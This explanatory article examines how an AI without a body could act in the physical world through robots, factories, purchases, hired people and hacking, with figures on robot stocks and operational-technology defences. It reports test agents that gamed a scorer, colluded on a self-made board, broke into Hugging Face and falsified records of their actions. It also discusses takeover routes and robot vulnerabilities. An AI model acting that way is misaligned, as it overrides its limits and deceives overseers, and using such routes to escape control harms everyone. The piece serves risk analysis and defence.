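# Robots and automated manufacturing as a route for a software-only AI to act in the physical world

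## Why an AI without a body would need machines

An AI system is a program that runs on computers, most often in a data centre, and by itself it can't lift a box, open a valve or replace a failed server. It can affect the physical world only through a machine that somebody else built or a person who acts on its behalf. Some researchers worry that a very capable AI might one day act against human interests, and newcomers to the subject often object that an AI has no body. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they list the objection on the book's website, under *We'd Lose*: "How can AI threaten us when it's stuck inside a computer?"

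The standard reply is that an AI without a body needs only an internet connection to act in the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker does from a desk. It can pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask them for help, much as crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. It can take control of robots by hacking them or by deceiving whoever controls them, and AI companies may themselves put it in charge of a fleet of robots.

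Some of the ways a software-only AI could act in the physical world are already in use. Hackers were interfering with industrial equipment through computers as early as 2010. Using money and hiring people is easier still. In San Francisco, a company called Andon Labs, which lets AI agents run real businesses to see how they behave, took a three-year lease on a shop and left the running of it to an agent named Luna, the trade outlet blooloop reported in April 2026. Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. It chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired some of them because, in Andon Labs' words, "Luna is smart, but she does not have a physical body." In August it fired one of them for chronic lateness, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is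 AI (And Can Fire You)*. Fortune (2026) described the same division of labour at the company's café, where the lead agent recruited a barista and AI makes the decisions while humans do the physical work.

A better version of the objection accepts that software can reach the physical world but questions whether it could do so at sufficient scale. *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in May 2023, argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Its example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that nuclear fission could make one, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign rather than building it himself. The Manhattan Project then took six years, billions of dollars and tens of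 thousands of people, and it was President Truman who decided how to use the bombs.

Szilard got his bomb with little more than a letter, but he had no control over it. An AI that relied on persuading people might likewise get plenty of help with no guarantee that the helpers would keep doing what it wanted. This is the main reason for thinking that it would need machines.

### Some definitions

A software-only AI runs on computers and has no machinery of its own, so it acts only through networks, people or machines that others built. It lacks actuators, which are devices that turn a signal into physical motion or force, such as motors, valves and robot arms. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) uses the word more narrowly, for the mechanisms that move a robot. The wider sense is more useful here because an AI that could open the valves of a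 chemical plant could do damage there without a robot.

An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine, usually fixed in place, that does factory work such as welding or handling parts. ISO requires it to be reprogrammable, multipurpose and programmable in at least three axes of motion, which rules out a press that repeats a single stroke. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, meant to work in places and use tools designed for people.

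Teleoperation is control of a robot by a person at a distance. Strictly, ISO doesn't class a teleoperated arm as a robot, because its definition requires some degree of autonomy. The distinction matters little to a software-only AI, since a machine that takes commands over a network from a distant person can in principle take them from a program. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) expect robots with general intelligence eventually, but think that in the meantime an advanced AI would probably act through humans or through narrow, remote-controlled machines such as drones.

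The size of the problem depends a good deal on which machines are counted. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, includes self-driving cars, drones and household robots among the millions of robots that could serve as the "arms and legs" of an AI. A count of factory arms would leave all of those out.

### Carlsmith on automated infrastructure

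*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) includes a short but influential paragraph on why machines would matter. The report examines the argument that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their designers did not intend, could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. (Carlsmith put the chance at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.) It lists ways a power-seeking system of this kind might gain power, including hacking, money, computing power, social influence and automated infrastructure. Carlsmith's examples of automated infrastructure are factories, laboratories, weapons systems, drones, vehicles and electrical grids. He judged that, other things equal, a misaligned AI could control these much more easily than infrastructure that depends on human labour.

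Carlsmith hardly argues for this, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. To run a factory full of people, an AI has to get them to work for it. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to do that. Whichever the AI uses has to keep working on every essential worker, and any of them might quit or call the police. Being found out would set the AI back because, as Carlsmith says elsewhere in the same list, power-seeking gets harder once humans have noticed it and are trying to stop it. A factory that runs on signals alone has no workforce to win over, so whoever can send it valid commands gets the output.

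Carlsmith thought general-purpose robots and precise, fast, flexible automated manufacturing were especially important. Control over these would give an AI "many further options for what to build/do". Someone who seizes a plant that can switch designs by loading a new file can make anything its tools and materials allow, possibly including better tools, whereas a production line that stamps car doors can make only car doors. Vermeer and colleagues reach a similar view from a security perspective. They rate general-purpose robots as riskier than specialised ones because an attacker can do more with a robot that can perform more kinds of action. A hacked humanoid, for example, can do far more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner.

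This argument depends heavily on the qualification "other things equal". Carlsmith expected factories and weapons systems to be among the most closely monitored places, so a plant with no workers might still be well guarded. He noted that manufacturing needs large, noticeable facilities, that a semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars, and that the usefulness of hacking skill depends on the defences of the day. He was also writing about a future in which much more of the world's infrastructure might run without people. The passage gives a reason to think that automation would make an AI's task easier, but it doesn't show that there is enough automation yet for the task to be feasible.

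The main alternative to robots is people, whom an AI could hire, persuade or threaten. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire humans, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site, with a median price of $25 per worker. About a third had come in through software channels, though this doesn't prove that an AI was acting alone. Workers could do about 92% of the 303 tasks remotely, so most of the trade wasn't in physical labor.

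### Three aims that need different amounts of machinery

People who disagree about whether an AI "needs robots" are often thinking of different outcomes: causing one physical effect, holding power over people, or surviving without people.

Causing a single physical effect requires the least machinery, and hackers have done it without robots. In 2023 a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, listed for Understanding AI the three most significant hacks of physical facilities in the previous fifteen years. In 2010 a computer worm, which most observers attribute to the American or Israeli government, slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. In 2015 hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut the power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. In 2021 ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol from Texas to the southeastern United States, for a few days through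 its billing system.

The newsletter found the list reassuring. It argued that even if AI made such attacks a hundred times as common and ten times as damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to human existence. There are two reasons to be less reassured. First, the Ukrainian blackout lasted only a few hours because utility workers bypassed the computers and restored the power themselves, and Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained workers like these may be scarce once robots do much of their work. Second, a single act could do enormous harm even if the AI controlled little machinery. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an extreme case in which a superintelligence needs no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

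Holding power over people is harder, because the control has to last while people try to undo it. Carlsmith calls their efforts "correction". Some correction would be easy, such as when a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and switches it off. An AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to correct. Nobody knows how many machines an AI would need to hold power. Carlsmith imagines armed drones and constant surveillance, but he also accepts that an AI might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. It might then need hardly any machinery of its own. In either case, people could still be doing most of the world's physical work.

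To survive without people, an AI would need machines to do all the physical work that keeps it running. The research group AI Impacts points out that AI systems run on electricity from a grid and that humans run the power plants, so if everyone died tomorrow, the AI would probably go down too. Understanding AI made the same point about the internet, which would soon stop if the staff of Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon all died. Robots could take over repairs to this infrastructure only if something also repaired the robots. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machinery that could survive and expand with no human work.

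In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes RAND research into whether an AI could kill every human being. The researchers found that it would need all four of the following: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial attack, and it would have to pursue them after society had collapsed.

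The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, answered that an AI would have no need to hurry, because humans who had lost control would probably not get it back. If that is right, it is little comfort that machines can't run a power station today, since an AI in control could keep people working there while it built their replacements. But if it is wrong, people could refuse to work or cut the power for as long as the AI depended on them. Understanding AI took the second view and expected any takeover to happen gradually over decades, with plenty of time to change course.

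### From commanding a machine to copying it

An AI that acted through machines would have up to five tasks, and the later ones would mostly build on the earlier ones.

1. It has to gain command of machines that belong to somebody else, by hacking, by deception or because the owner handed them over.
2. It has to operate them with skill, which for a valve means sending one signal and for a pair of robot hands means coping with objects that slip, bend and turn up in the wrong place.
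3. It has to keep them running: power, spare parts, repairs.
4. It has to produce more of them, if the existing stock is too small or of the wrong kind.
5. The production has to copy itself, so that machines make the machines that make machines, right down to the motors and chips, without human labour anywhere along the line.

The world's division of labour constrains the last of these most. Every industrial tool, from oil refineries to electron microscopes, "relies on another layer of tools below them", the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov said in a podcast that Understanding AI quoted.

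Some harm is possible even if one link in this chain fails. Suppose that robots are easy to hack but very bad at handling unfamiliar objects. An attacker could still black out a city, because switching off a substation takes no dexterity, but only people could repair the lines afterwards. Or suppose that robots become skilful but still break down every few weeks. An AI that held power over people could order them to do the repairs, but if it had killed them, it would gradually run out of working machines and soon lose its electricity.

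Command is the link with the widest effect. If owners could reliably keep intruders out of their machines, and never gave an untrustworthy AI control of them, they would block the machine route to all three aims, and an AI would have to rely on whatever people it could recruit. Self-copying production matters mainly to an AI that meant to outlive humanity, which would need it once its existing machines and spare parts ran out. A single act of sabotage does not require it, and an AI that can make people work for it may not need it much.

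## Robots in use today

Most robots can either handle objects or move around, but not both. Factories have millions of arms that weld, lift and assemble but are fixed in place. Homes, warehouses and battlefields have tens of millions of machines that drive or fly but cannot grip anything. An AI would need both abilities to do general physical work. Humanoids come closest to combining them, but only tens of thousands exist.

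### Factory arms

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in the world's factories at 5 million for 2025. The figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, and is 9% higher than the year before and more than twice that of seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots during the year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 older ones must have dropped out of the count. If that is a fair guide to how fast robots wear out, an AI that controlled all of them would need about 190,000 new ones a year to keep the number from shrinking.

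The typical industrial robot is a jointed arm bolted to the floor. It can reach a few metres at most, and what it can do depends on the tool at its end, such as a welding gun, a paint nozzle or a gripper. The photographs that accompany IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) show arms welding car bodies, stacking 11 kg boxes of liquor, sanding wood, cutting cheese, moving blood samples and assembling other robots. Each arm does its own job at a station that engineers have built around it, and people or other machines have to bring it the parts. An intruder who took over a welding arm could ruin a lot of cars or injure anyone standing nearby, but couldn't send the arm to do a different job elsewhere.

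China has far more of these arms than any other country. It installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the IFR. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,000, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer than 25,000. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots that went into Chinese factories.

The existing stock is a little less lopsided. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) put the Chinese stock at 2,027,000 in 2024, which is about 44% of the world's. IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) put Europe's at about 821,000 and the Americas' at about 542,000. The Chinese government alone could therefore cut an AI off from more than two-fifths of the world's industrial robots by shutting it out of Chinese factories.

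China is much less automated relative to its workforce. The usual measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR (2026) put South Korea first with 1,066, ahead of Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469, and put the world average at 152. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives more of the same November figures, with 452 for Japan, 323 for the United States, 240 for the European Union and 193 for China, which ranks nineteenth. China's density has risen by 147% in five years, but its factories still employ a very large number of people.

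Even South Korea has more than nine manufacturing employees for every robot. The world average is about 66, which implies a manufacturing workforce of some 330 million. These ratios suggest that a factory that could run without its staff is still unusual. They don't measure how much of the work robots do, since one arm may replace several welders and another may only help somebody pack boxes.

### Machines that move

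Arms are a tiny part of what the world now builds under the name of robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated production in 2025 by type:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 66% |
| Drones | 16 million | 32% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 1% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 0.2% |
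| Humanoids | 16,000 | 0.03% |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. A robot vacuum can reach the floor of one home, or one storey of it, and can do very little there except clean. About two-thirds of the 50 million robots the world makes each year are machines of roughly this kind.

Businesses buy far fewer mobile robots, though these are more capable. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The next largest category was hospitality robots, most of which guide visitors or let someone attend remotely, followed by floor-cleaning robots.

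A warehouse carrier is typically a low vehicle that picks up a shelf or pallet and drives it across a smooth floor. One carrier in the IFR's photographs moves 20 tonnes at once. But carriers need flat ground, and they need a person or another machine to handle the goods. In another photograph, carriers take pallets from a depot to a warehouse, where trucks with human drivers take over.

Amazon has more than a million robots, most of them for moving goods around its warehouses. At the 2025 rate, the whole professional market would take more than eight years to sell that many logistics robots. The IFR's sales figures probably miss many robots, though, because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers with no adjustment for the rest of the industry, and because Amazon builds robots for its own use. With so many robots under one owner, an AI that got into Amazon's systems could bring a large part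 of American retail to a halt. But it could not send the robots that carry goods to work on a power station, because they have no hands and need a warehouse floor.

Quadrupeds cope much better with stairs and rough ground. Denain and Rivière attribute the demand for them to inspection, security and surveillance, jobs that mainly require the robot to walk somewhere and look. Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree, sell basic models for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges. A quadruped can carry an arm on its back, but it usually carries a camera or another sensor.

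Drones can reach more places than other robots. A small one can cross a river or a fence, look through a window, drop something or crash into a target. The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly factories and workshops can make them. Production there of the type that a pilot steers through an onboard camera passed two million a year. Carlsmith describes an AI that holds power with armed drones and constant surveillance, and millions of the kind of machine it would need already exist. Drones are of little use for maintenance, since they can find a break in a power line but a person still has to climb up and repair it.

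### Who or what controls them

There seems to be no count of the world's robots by how they are controlled, but they can be roughly divided into scripted, teleoperated and autonomous types. A scripted robot repeats movements that a technician has stored in it, while an autonomous one chooses its movements based on what its sensors detect, though often within a very narrow job.

Most factory arms are probably scripted. A technician guides the arm through its positions with a handheld controller, or works them out in a simulation, and the arm then repeats them thousands of times. Some arms now use cameras to find loose parts in a box, so the distinction between scripted and autonomous is becoming less clear. Robot vacuums and many warehouse carriers are autonomous in that they find their own way around obstacles, but they don't choose their tasks. People fly most drones, at least during the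 most important part of the flight. Surgical robots follow a surgeon's hand movements, and hospitals bought about 8,400 of them in 2025.

Based on Epoch AI's figures, roughly two-thirds of the robots built in 2025 navigate on their own while doing a simple task, nearly a third are aircraft that mostly have a human pilot, and about one in a hundred is an arm that mostly follows a script. These are guesses based on the type of machine, and they are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

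According to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the IFR counts a robot as humanoid only if it looks like a human and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans. It doesn't need legs, so a two-armed torso on wheels can qualify. Yet the IFR also reports that most current humanoid applications are specialised and "often require human teleoperation", so some of the robots in its tally may rely on human operators for much of their apparent autonomy.

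The three types of control leave an AI with different amounts to do. To use a scripted arm, it has to write a new script that suits the parts and tools at that station. An autonomous carrier will do its usual job on request and nothing else. A teleoperated humanoid offers the most freedom, but the AI would have to replace the human operator's skill with its own, which is far harder than getting a login.

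### How many humanoids there are

Counts for 2025 vary widely. The IFR counted about 7,000, the research firm Omdia more than 13,000 (according to Fortune, 2026), Epoch AI 16,000, and the market research firm IDC (2026) more than 18,000.

Much of the gap comes from definitions. The IFR counts only humanoids that are taller than 140 cm and meant for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment. According to Reuters, it also leaves out consumer and military models. The height limit excludes a lot of robots, because many of the most popular humanoids are small. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, describes Unitree's G1 and AGIBOT's X series as the "workhorses" of the small end of the market.

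Counts for the first half of 2026 vary just as widely, but all are much higher. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). That is more than IDC counted in all of 2025. IDC valued the market at just over $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot.

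Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). China's share of purchases is lower, at about 78% by IDC's figures, so roughly a fifth of the world's new humanoids are Chinese machines shipped abroad. AGIBOT shipped about 9,700 in the half-year and Unitree more than 7,000, together about three-quarters of Counterpoint's total. Despite the attention they get, the American makers Figure AI and Tesla are much smaller, and each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported by Fortune.

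### Who buys humanoids, and for what

Most humanoid robots are bought for purposes other than labour. IDC found that 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performance and display, and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8% in 2025. In data-collection centres, robots perform everyday tasks, often with people guiding them, and developers use the recordings to train AI models for future robots.

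Counterpoint's breakdown for the same six months is similar. Entertainment, education, research and data collection made up more than 60% of shipments (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Guiding visitors and helping shoppers took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. With a total of 22,000 shipped, that is about 2,900 humanoids for manufacturing and 1,100 for logistics.

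Smart Analytics Global's figures are very different. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports the firm's finding that "industrial and commercial" applications made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Much of the difference may come from what counts as "commercial". AGIBOT's small X2 is popular in China's rental market for shows and events. One firm could classify a robot hired to dance in a shopping centre as commercial because it earns money, while another classifies it as entertainment. That robot shouldn't count as evidence that humanoids can replace manual workers, so the narrower figures from Counterpoint and IDC are the better guide to that question.

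Some of the factory work is real. 杨 reports that groups of AGIBOT's G2 robots are working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot, another Chinese maker, announced in March 2026 that its heavy-duty S1, a two-armed robot on wheels, had passed acceptance tests on a production line at the battery manufacturer CATL. Galbot also has robots in pharmacies with no shop staff. UBTECH, which sells mainly to makers of cars and electronics, raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

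But a sale to a factory doesn't show that the robot does useful work there. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were still only running small trials, mostly with fewer than ten humanoids and always with fewer than a hundred. She also said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for improving AI models. So the IFR's count of 7,000, though already the strictest, seems to include many robots that do no productive work. Even the shops are also used to gather training data. Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids "can't do much genuinely useful work", so most of the demand is for research or marketing.

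The share of humanoids that goes to research and display is falling, quickly if IDC is right, and these proportions may be out of date by 2028. For now, the number of humanoids shipped is a poor measure of the physical work an AI could do with them.

### Hands compared with workers

Rough estimates are enough to compare the number of mobile robots that have hands with the number of people who do manual work, though there is no official figure for either.

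A generous estimate is that 100,000 humanoid robots will be able to pick up a tool and carry it to a job by the end of 2026. IDC's count for 2025 is 18,000, and Epoch AI's growth trend suggests about 5,000 from earlier years. Bank of America expects another 90,000 to ship in 2026, according to Reuters. That forecast looks optimistic, since even the highest count for the first half of the year would leave 60,000 to ship in the second. These figures add up to about 113,000, but some of the robots have surely broken, and others are small models for classrooms and stages, without hands suited to work.

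Denain and Rivière write that "billions of people do physical work", which implies at least two billion. On these figures there is one humanoid for every 20,000 manual workers. No humanoid today works day and night without a break, but if each one did, it would work about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, and the ratio would be equivalent to about one for every 5,000.

The comparison leaves out robots that combine an arm with a wheeled or four-legged base but don't look human enough to count as humanoids, and there is no good count of these. Even if all 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025 had a working pair of hands, and far fewer do, the total would be about one machine for every 6,000 people. Counting only humanoids that went to factories and warehouses changes the ratio much more, in the other direction. Counterpoint's figures imply about 4,000 of those in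 the first half of 2026, or one for every 500,000 manual workers.

The shortage of hands would matter most to an AI that meant to survive without people. If humanity disappeared at the end of 2026, the remaining robots would have to keep the mines, power stations, railways and chip plants running with perhaps one pair of mobile hands for every 20,000 former workers. Even if this ratio were ten times too low, there would be only one pair for every 2,000.

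## How an AI could come to command machines

Nearly every robot and factory belongs to somebody, so a software-only AI would have to get machines, or control of them, from their owners. The owners might connect it to their equipment to save money. It might also buy parts or whole robots, or break into the networks that run the equipment. Its success would depend on how a factory turns commands into movement and on who can stop a command along the way.

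### From an order to a motor

Operational technology is the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from office computers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the American standards agency NIST, covers factory controls, railways, heating systems and electronic door locks. Most of these rely on control loops. A sensor measures something, such as a tank's temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target, known as a set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve. The loop repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

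Suppose a customer orders 500 steel brackets from a factory. Planning software books a machine for Tuesday and reserves the steel. The job travels over the plant network to the machine's controller, a small, rugged computer that holds a program for making that bracket. The controller runs the program and sends commands to the drives, the power electronics that feed current to the motors, setting how far and how fast to move.

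| Layer | What it accepts | Where people or devices can check or stop a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Orders, schedules, stock levels | Managers approve orders, and staff may notice odd ones |
| Plant network | Messages between approved computers | Firewalls and one-way links block traffic or record it |
| Machine controller | Programs, set points, start and stop commands | A key switch can block new programs, and operators watch alarms on a screen |
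| Drive | Target speeds, positions or forces | Built-in limits apply, and a safety circuit can cut the motor's power |

An AI with access to a plant's planning software could order 5,000 brackets instead of 500 while knowing very little about the machinery, but it could only order things the plant already has programs to make. With access to a machine's controller, it could change the machine's movements, if it understood that particular machine and the tools attached to it. An AI in a distant data centre would probably never command the motors directly, because the fastest control loops can't wait for a message to cross the internet. It would send programs or targets to the controller, which would run those loops locally.

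NIST recommends a buffer network between office and plant, with separate logins on each side, and in some places a gateway that passes data in only one direction. If the gateway only lets data out, an AI on the outside can watch the whole process but can't change it. NIST also advises owners to keep the key on each controller in the "Run" position except while somebody is programming it. Where the key works as a physical lock, an intruder can't turn it remotely.

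### Permission

Many owners already use AI in their plants, mostly to predict and advise. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with counterparts in six other countries, describes how AI is used at each level of a plant's systems. Some modern controllers run small models that spot anomalies or balance loads. At higher levels, models detect early signs of failure and suggest when to service a machine. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly run on the business network, where they may process data sent from the plant.

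Equipment owners are drawn to AI because it could save them money. In a hypothetical example from CISA, an owner wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If the model only gives advice, somebody has to be paid to make the decision, and that person is slower than the machine. An owner who finds that the advice is nearly always right will be tempted to let the model act on it.

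Equipment makers may partly decide for owners whether their machines use AI. CISA says some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. It also tells owners to expect "intelligent devices" that can change how equipment is controlled. If one supplier put the same model into equipment for thousands of plants, that model could gain some access to all of them without their owners having thought much about it. CISA tells buyers to ask where such models run, whether the equipment works without the supplier's cloud, and how to turn off the AI features.

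CISA's guidance also advises owners to limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved, send data out of the plant rather than let the AI in, and log the AI's actions under its own identity. Owners should also be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual operation. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An owner who followed all this advice would give an AI very little control over machines, but the guidance is voluntary. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run the plant by hand, in which case manual operation would no longer be a working fallback.

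Of the three ways, permission is the hardest to defend against with ordinary security. A firewall keeps out people without a login, but this AI has a login. Its commands are valid, and most of them are probably useful. The owner can revoke the login, but only after noticing that something is wrong, and only if the plant can run without the AI. Revoking it might be very expensive for a warehouse company that had let one system direct all its carriers for five years.

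### Purchase

An AI with money could order parts instead of breaking into other people's networks. Online manufacturers such as Protolabs and Xometry take a customer's design file, quote a price automatically, and supply the part by machining, moulding or 3D printing. Circuit-board makers work similarly. The customer never has to meet anyone. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, already has most of what it would need to place an order.

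People still do much of the work of turning a digital design into a delivered part. Software can convert a drawing into tool movements, but somebody at the workshop usually clamps the metal in place, inspects the finished part, packs it and gives it to a courier. Any of these people could question an order, and so could a bank or a customs officer. This may not give much protection, because a machinist who cuts a bracket rarely knows what it is for. People would probably catch a gun part more often than a robot part.

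Somebody then has to assemble the parts when they arrive, and the AI has no hands. It could hire a person or buy robots that already work. At about $30,000 each, 100 humanoids would cost $3 million. They would come with the owner's login, so the AI wouldn't have to hack them. Their usefulness to the AI would depend on how skilfully it can operate a robot.

Buying robots also has limits. Makers still ship so few humanoids that an order for several thousand would be hard to hide. Somebody has to rent a building (as Andon Labs did for Luna), unpack the robots and pay the electricity bill. The maker may also stay connected to the robots and be able to change their software after the sale.

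Above all, a customer doesn't control the factory, so the supplier can stop work as soon as the payments stop or the police contact it. Buying would suit an AI that wanted to build up its machinery quietly while the economy ran as normal, but it wouldn't work for an AI that had killed its suppliers.

### Intrusion

The clearest case of software damaging machinery is still Stuxnet, a computer worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a removable drive. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide but damaged machinery at only one site, because its developers had written it for one particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives.

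Stuxnet is evidence that software can wreck equipment in a guarded, disconnected plant, and that doing so took detailed knowledge of that plant. Like Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackout attack and the other well-known attacks on physical facilities stopped or damaged things. There seems to be no public case of anyone breaking into a factory and making it produce something they wanted, which an AI would have to do to build more machines this way.

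Robots have had serious flaws too, and many of the published ones are in machines from the Chinese maker Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found in the wireless setup of two Unitree quadrupeds and two Unitree humanoids. The flaw gave a nearby attacker complete control, and an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public in September after the company stopped answering. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

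Unitree robots had security problems both before and after that one. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports a hidden way into an earlier Unitree robot, which the company said did not affect newer models. In a talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu and two colleagues describe a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. They also took control of a robot by feeding instructions to its onboard AI agent. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports another Bluetooth takeover of the G1, which a researcher published in August 2026. It also reports flaws in Shark robot vacuums and in a military-style robot dog.

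Unitree's security may look worse than its rivals' partly because researchers can afford its robots, as IEEE Spectrum points out. There is little research on robot security in general. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) gathered about 130 sources and classed only 15 of them as direct tests on four-legged robots. But makers do differ in their security. Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot quadrupeds its own cryptographic keys, whereas Unitree's robots have shared credentials across whole fleets, so anyone who learned one robot's credentials had them for every robot in the fleet.

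Factory arms are vulnerable too. In May 2026 the arm maker Universal Robots disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach the controller over the network run commands on it without logging in. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10. The danger came mainly from inside the plant because, according to TechRadar, the company doesn't design its arms to face the internet. TechRadar also reported that the American authorities knew of no attack that had used the flaw. A software update fixes it, but arms without the update remain vulnerable.

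### AI agents as intruders

Human hackers and researchers did all of this. The best evidence on whether AI agents would break into a company unasked comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating on a message board the agents had set up themselves (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack.

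OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible by mistake, and the agents tried to cheat. They targeted Hugging Face for clues about how the automated scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, they were running their own code on the company's servers and moving deeper into its systems. They divided up the work, and some deliberately risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the rest. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified commands, all on a small scale.

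This is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a real company for reasons of their own and keep at it for days, but much weaker evidence that they can take control of physical equipment. The published account describes an attack on servers and datasets, with no robot or controller involved. To get from an office network to a machine, the agents would have had to cross into a separate plant network and then understand the industrial process there. They would also have had to make fewer mistakes, because hundreds of agents can try things on a server and fail with little consequence, while a failed experiment on a production line may stop the line and bring a technician to investigate.

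The difference is smaller when a cloud service runs the machines. Qu and colleagues reached the G1 humanoids through an ordinary internet service, roughly the kind the OpenAI agents had shown they could attack. An AI that got into such a service wouldn't need to cross a plant network.

### From one machine to many

Breaking into one factory usually gives an attacker access to that factory alone. The next has equipment from other makers that uses different protocols, some of them proprietary. NIST estimates that operational technology lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers, so a single plant may contain several generations of it. Even identical robot arms in two factories run different programs, because each has its own parts, tools and surroundings. To repurpose 1,000 arms at 100 sites, an AI would need to learn 100 layouts.

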